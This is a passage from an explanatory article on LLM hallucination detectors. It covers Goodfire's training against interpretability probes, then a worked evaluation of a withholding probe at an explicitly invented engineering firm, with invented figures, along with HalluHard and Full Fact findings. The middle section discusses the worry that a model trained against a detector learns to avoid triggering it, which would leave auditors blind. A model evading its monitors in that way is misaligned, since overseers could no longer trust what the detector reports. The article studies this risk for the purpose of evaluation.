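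The trained model kept most of its other abilities. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed within about one point of the original's, except for a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It made about as many checkable claims per answer as before training (63.4 compared with 63.6), and Gemini preferred its answers to the original's 50.9% of the time.

Inserting corrections during writing lowered the number of claims to 59.1, about 7% below the original. If the 58% refers to the number of hallucinations per answer, removing 7% of claims at random would account for about 7 of the 58 points. The researchers also saw that the text of answers occasionally deteriorated after many corrections.

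### Whether the detector survived

The monitoring probe still worked after training. When it read the trained model's own activations as the model wrote, 85% of the claims it flagged were hallucinations, and it caught 56% of all hallucinations. Its AUROC before training was 0.94 on neatly separated claims, but that is a different measure on easier input, so the figures don't show whether the probe lost accuracy.

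The evidence is better for the two reward probes, which training optimized against. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among candidate corrections, running them first on the frozen model and then on the trained one. The share of successful corrections and retractions was essentially the same either way, though this comparison comes from a single run.

Training on internal signals is controversial because researchers also hope to use those signals to audit models, and some critics call it "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to Goodfire's approach because a model penalized for whatever a detector finds may learn to avoid setting off the detector instead of changing its behaviour. The detector would then flag fewer problems whether or not the model had improved, and auditors could no longer rely on it.

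Goodfire's main reply is that the probes read activations from the frozen copy. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's shorter account of the same work, argues that the model therefore learns to write text that scores well and is not directly trained to alter those activations. It concludes that in this experiment changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The full paper is more cautious and accepts that more training could change the result.

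The reply is convincing for this one experiment, which trained a 12-billion-parameter model for 360 steps. But a frozen probe makes mistakes, and training can favour text that the probe scores too highly. The final evaluation might not reveal this, because Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled both the probes' training data and the test results, using much the same prompts and search tools. Prasad and colleagues did check many labels by hand.

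A detector used in training needs to be checked by a method that played no part in that training. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* suggests training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with another. The training techniques must need little compute because they run constantly, while a test before release can use slower and more thorough ones. Goodfire acknowledges that there is a real tension between using interpretability for training and using it for testing, and that its proposed solutions are hypothetical. It also notes that the most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, which limits how independent two of them can be.

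## A test of one detector from start to finish

This example uses an invented engineering firm and invented results, but the arithmetic is the same as in a real evaluation. The firm's staff ask a chatbot about materials, suppliers and building rules, and also use it for calculations, short programs and drafts of letters. The firm wants to add a probe that scores every answer, and to withhold the answers that look most suspect.

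### What a mistake costs

The firm first estimates the time lost to each outcome, because this determines where the threshold should be. When the system withholds an answer, an employee needs an estimated 5 minutes to look up the fact. A wrong answer loses 20 minutes on average, mostly in redoing work, and a right answer loses none. Compared with withholding, a right answer therefore saves 5 minutes and a wrong one wastes 15. The error penalty, L, is 15/5 = 3, so an answer is worth giving if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

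A false refusal costs 5 minutes. Withholding a wrong answer also costs 5 minutes, but it avoids a loss of 20.

A system can do well on average and still make a rare, disastrous mistake, so the firm excludes questions where a mistake could injure someone, such as those about load limits. Staff have to look up those answers. Before anyone sees a result, the firm also writes down the limits that the system must meet.

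### Splitting the questions

The firm collects 4,000 questions that staff have asked. It uses 2,000 to fit the probe, 1,000 to set the threshold and 1,000 for the test. Questions that depend on the same document go into the same set. Otherwise the probe could do well on the test by relying on features of particular documents used in fitting.

The mix of questions also affects the result. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models with short questions about artworks and research papers, some obscure but real and others invented. The models tended to abstain on the invented items but guess on the obscure ones. A test full of invented products would make the firm's chatbot look more careful than it is, so the firm keeps plenty of questions about obscure real products.

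The model answers each question once, using the finished product's prompt, which has a new line explaining that the system may withhold answers. The firm stores these answers and applies every withholding method to them, so no method can gain from a lucky set of answers.

The firm then tries each possible threshold on the second set and picks the one that wastes the least time. On that set, this threshold releases 70% of the answers and loses 2,700 minutes per 1,000 questions. The loss figure is slightly optimistic because the firm picked the threshold to suit those questions. The firm keeps this threshold from here on. If it changes the threshold after seeing the test results, it needs a new set of test questions.

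### Auditing the labels

An LLM judge marks the answers, and people check its marks, which is slow. The two annotators in *HalluHard* took around ten hours to label just over 120 claims about research papers, and they disagreed on 7.5% of the judgments about whether a source supported a claim.

The firm can save some effort because only the labels on withheld answers affect the estimated benefit of the detector. When the detector releases an answer, the employee gets exactly what they would have got without the detector, so a wrong label adds the same error to both sides of the main comparison. Two engineers therefore check all 316 answers that the detector withholds in the test. They also check 200 randomly chosen released answers, because those labels affect the risk estimate and comparisons with other methods. The firm mixes the two groups so that the engineers can't tell which answers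 were withheld.

They find that the judge rejected 16 right answers among the withheld ones. Under the judge's labels, each of these counts as 15 minutes saved, but withholding a right answer actually wastes 5 minutes. Correcting the labels lowers the estimated saving from 1,960 minutes per 1,000 questions to 1,640. Among the released answers, they find that the judge rejected one right answer and accepted one wrong one.

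### Four things to beat

The firm compares the detector with four alternatives. The first leaves the chatbot unchanged. The second withholds 316 answers at random, and the third withholds the 316 longest, because wrong answers tend to be longer. The fourth adds an instruction to the prompt to reply "I don't know" unless the model is at least 75% sure.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Minutes lost |
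|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 780 | 220 | 0 | 4,400 |
| Random withholding | 534 | 150 | 316 | 4,580 |
| Longest answers withheld | 561 | 123 | 316 | 4,040 |
| Prompt to abstain | 690 | 120 | 190 | 3,350 |
| Detector | 625 | 59 | 316 | 2,760 |

Random withholding cuts wrong answers by about a third but wastes more time than doing nothing. The prompt takes almost no effort to add and gives 65 more right answers than the detector, but twice as many wrong ones. The firm needs the detector's results at other thresholds to see whether the detector or the prompt is better at choosing what to withhold.

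| Share answered | Right | Wrong | Risk | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 780 | 220 | 22% | 4,400 |
| 90% | 756 | 144 | 16% | 3,380 |
| 81% | 710 | 100 | 12% | 2,950 |
| 68% (chosen threshold) | 625 | 59 | 9% | 2,760 |
| 50% | 474 | 26 | 5% | 3,020 |
| 30% | 292 | 8 | 3% | 3,660 |

When both answer 81% of the questions, the detector gives 20 more right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones than the prompt. It also passes the test that Yona and colleagues recommend, which requires more right answers at the same error rate. With 120 wrong answers, like the prompt, it would give 735 right ones instead of 690.

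The full curve is also useful because the firm's estimates of lost time may be wrong. If a wrong answer wasted 10 minutes instead of 20, the firm would lose 2,170 minutes at the chosen threshold, only slightly less than the 2,200 it would lose with no detector. Answering 90% of the questions would reduce the loss to 1,940 minutes.

### Intervals from paired answers

Every method uses the same 1,000 questions, so the firm can calculate the time difference on each question and then average the differences. Compared with no intervention, the detector saves 15 minutes on each of 161 questions, loses 5 minutes on each of 155 and makes no difference to the other 684. The average saving is 1.64 minutes per question. The 95% interval is ±0.38 minutes, which is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the 1,000 differences, divided by √1,000. The same calculation gives an average saving of 0.59 ± 0.33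 minutes compared with the prompt and 1.28 ± 0.35 minutes compared with withholding the longest answers.

Pairing matters even more for small differences, such as the system's effect on questions that the chatbot already answers well. Yona and colleagues warn that tuning a model to refuse obscure questions often makes it evasive about well-known facts, or less helpful with reasoning, coding and creative work. They recommend testing all of these but don't suggest how large a loss to accept. The firm decides to accept a loss of up to 4 percentage points on each and runs 1,000 tasks of each kind on both the old chatbot and the finished product.

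On well-known facts, the old chatbot gets 950 questions right. The new system loses 30 of those right answers but gains 10 that the old one got wrong, so it gets 930 right. Withholding an answer can't correct it, so the 10 gains came from differences in the answers themselves, which the two versions wrote separately and with slightly different prompts. The same variation probably caused some of the 30 losses.

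With b answers lost and c restored out of n questions:

net loss = (b − c)/n

95% interval = ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For the firm's test, the square root is √(40 − 0.4), or about 6.3, and the interval is ±1.2 points. The table compares this with a test of 200 questions with the same rates.

| Questions | Lost | Restored | Net loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 10 | 2 points | 0.8 to 3.2 |
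| 200 | 6 | 2 | 2 points | −0.8 to 4.8 |

The loss in the smaller test is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Eight coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as its six losses and two gains 29% of the time. If the true loss is 2 points, a test with 200 questions will show a statistically significant loss less than a third of the time, while one with 1,000 will do so nearly 90% of the time. A developer who tests 200 questions and reports "no significant loss of helpfulness" has shown very little. Yet if staff ask 50,000 easy questions a year, a loss of 2 points means 1,000 fewer right answers.

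Ignoring the pairing would also hide the loss. If the firm treated 95% and 93% as results from two unrelated sets of 1,000 questions, the interval around the 2-point drop would be ±2.1 points, just wide enough to include zero.

The firm therefore requires the worse end of the interval to be within the limit of 4 points, rather than asking whether the loss is significant. This prevents a detector from passing only because the test was too small to detect a loss. The worse end is 3.2 points in the test with 1,000 questions, which meets the requirement, and 4.8 points in the test with 200, which doesn't.

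Each of the other three tests is scored differently. An answer to a reasoning problem has to match the known answer, and a program has to pass automated tests. For creative work, a reader marks each draft as usable or not without knowing which version produced it. The creative test matters for a probe that looks for fabricated names, because short stories are full of them.

### Why one answer per question is not enough

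*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, shows why the firm also has to repeat its questions. Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 of those questions, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer at all. Some chatbots also presented outdated information as current. Because staff marked answers to only 22 questions, the report is better evidence that answers change than of how often they change across all subjects.

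SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT was asked the same question 10 times the answers kept changing* describes the same problem in older experiments, from 2024 and 2025, in which repeating the same prompt ten times produced consistent results in only about 73% of cases.

An answer can also change without getting better. In an earlier trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing its fact checks. Grok, xAI's chatbot, attributed an invented remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact check appeared, it corrected that error but stated that Mamdani was not the mayor. A check limited to the original error would have counted this as an improvement.

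OpenAI and Google objected that the trial used developer access, which differs from the products most people use. The objection is reasonable, and it is why the firm tests its finished product. Google added that the Gemini website consistently debunked the claims when the company retested them. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the fact checks were already online, so the retest can't show how the website would have answered earlier.

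The firm asks each of its 1,000 test questions on five different days. It uses the first day's answers for the main results, as it decided in advance, and the answers from all five days to measure consistency. On the first day, 59 wrong answers get past the detector. Over the five days, 118 different questions produce a released wrong answer, so testing on the first day alone would have missed half of them. Consistency in Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* also includes giving materially the same answer when a question is reworded, which the firm could test in the same way.

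However, repeating questions can't replace asking many different ones. Suppose the model is right half the time on a fifth of the questions and always right or always wrong on each of the others. Asking 200 questions five times takes as many answers as asking 1,000 questions once, but the interval around the model's accuracy is ±5.0 points instead of ±2.6.

### Moving from short questions to conversations

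The firm set its threshold using single questions with short answers, but staff often ask several questions in a row. *HalluHard* gives some idea of how much this could matter. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. A language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions after each one. The models under test had to cite sources for their factual claims.

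An automated judge read the sources, including full PDFs, and checked whether each one existed and supported the claim. The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search. The rates in the programming row are percentages of whole replies, and those in the three rows above it are percentages of claims.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, web search |
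|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The judge counts even a true claim as a hallucination if its source supports only part of it or if the citation has a wrong page number, so Claude's 60% rate doesn't mean that 60% of its claims were false. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

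Search helped most on research and medicine, but with search Claude did slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law. Search also changed the kind of error. On research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's citations of missing or misdescribed sources from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of the model's claims still went beyond what the source supported. A detector that learned to spot invented references would miss most of these unsupported claims.

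Fan and colleagues' error rates illustrate how a fixed threshold would perform when errors are more common, although they did not test any detector. The firm's detector releases 80% of right answers and 27% of wrong ones. If it did the same with claims of which 60% were wrong, about a third of the released claims would be wrong. If 30% were wrong, about 13% of the released claims would be wrong, compared with 9% in the firm's own test. An answer that only just passes the threshold is 75% likely to be right in that test, but would be only 36% likely to be right at a 60% error rate.

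If the detector wrongly flags 20% of correct claims, independently of one another, a reply with ten correct claims has an 89% chance of containing at least one flagged claim. For long replies, the firm therefore has to withhold single claims rather than whole replies, and it should count how many correct claims remain. Fan and colleagues judge five random claims from each reply. A model that made only five safe claims would score well under this method, although they argue that it keeps models from scoring well by making fewer claims.

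Hallucination rates rose in later turns in law, research and medicine, but fell in programming. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes. They found that 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn came up again later, depending on the model. Since most did not, repetition may be only part of the explanation. The follow-up questions also asked for more specific detail, which is harder to get right, while the programming conversations narrowed to easier problems.

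To separate the two explanations, the firm asks each of 500 new questions twice, once as an opening message and once after four scripted messages on a related subject. Before the system withholds any answers, 22% are wrong when the question opens the conversation and 40% are wrong when it comes later. With the threshold unchanged, the system releases 294 of the later answers, and 54 of them (18%) are wrong.

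The firm could choose a stricter threshold for conversations. A threshold suited to a 40% error rate would withhold about 59% of the later answers, and 11% of the released ones would still be wrong. The firm may also need a new threshold when it changes the model's settings. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

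### The decision

The firm's rule is that the worse end of every 95% interval must be within the limit it set in advance.

| Test | Result | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved per question, compared with no intervention | 1.64 ± 0.38 | Above 0 | Pass |
| Minutes saved, compared with the prompt | 0.59 ± 0.33 | Above 0 | Pass |
| Minutes saved, compared with withholding the longest answers | 1.28 ± 0.35 | Above 0 | Pass |
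| Released answers that are wrong | 8.6% ± 2.1 | 12% | Pass |
| Questions with a released wrong answer on any of five days | 11.8% ± 2.0 | 15% | Pass |
| Loss on well-known facts | 2.0 points ± 1.2 | 4 points | Pass |
| Loss on reasoning | 0.7 points ± 1.3 | 4 points | Pass |
| Loss on coding | 1.3 points ± 1.3 | 4 points | Pass |
| Loss on creative tasks | 1.8 points ± 1.3 | 4 points | Pass |
| Released answers that are wrong, later in a conversation | 18% ± 4 | 12% | Fail |

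Failing any of the first three tests would have ended the project. If the detector had saved no more time than the prompt, for example, the firm would have had no reason to build it. Failing any of the others means the firm can't release the system for that use. Requiring ten passes means a good system will sometimes fail by chance, but the conversation result is too far over its limit for chance to be a likely explanation.

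The planned system therefore fails the test, because staff would use it in conversations. The detector still helps in later messages, where staff would lose about 4.2 minutes per question with it and 8.0 without it. But staff who had learned to expect one wrong answer in eleven or twelve would get nearly one in five, with no warning of the change. The firm can release the system for opening questions only, or it can collect conversations, use them to set a separate threshold, and repeat the test with new questions.
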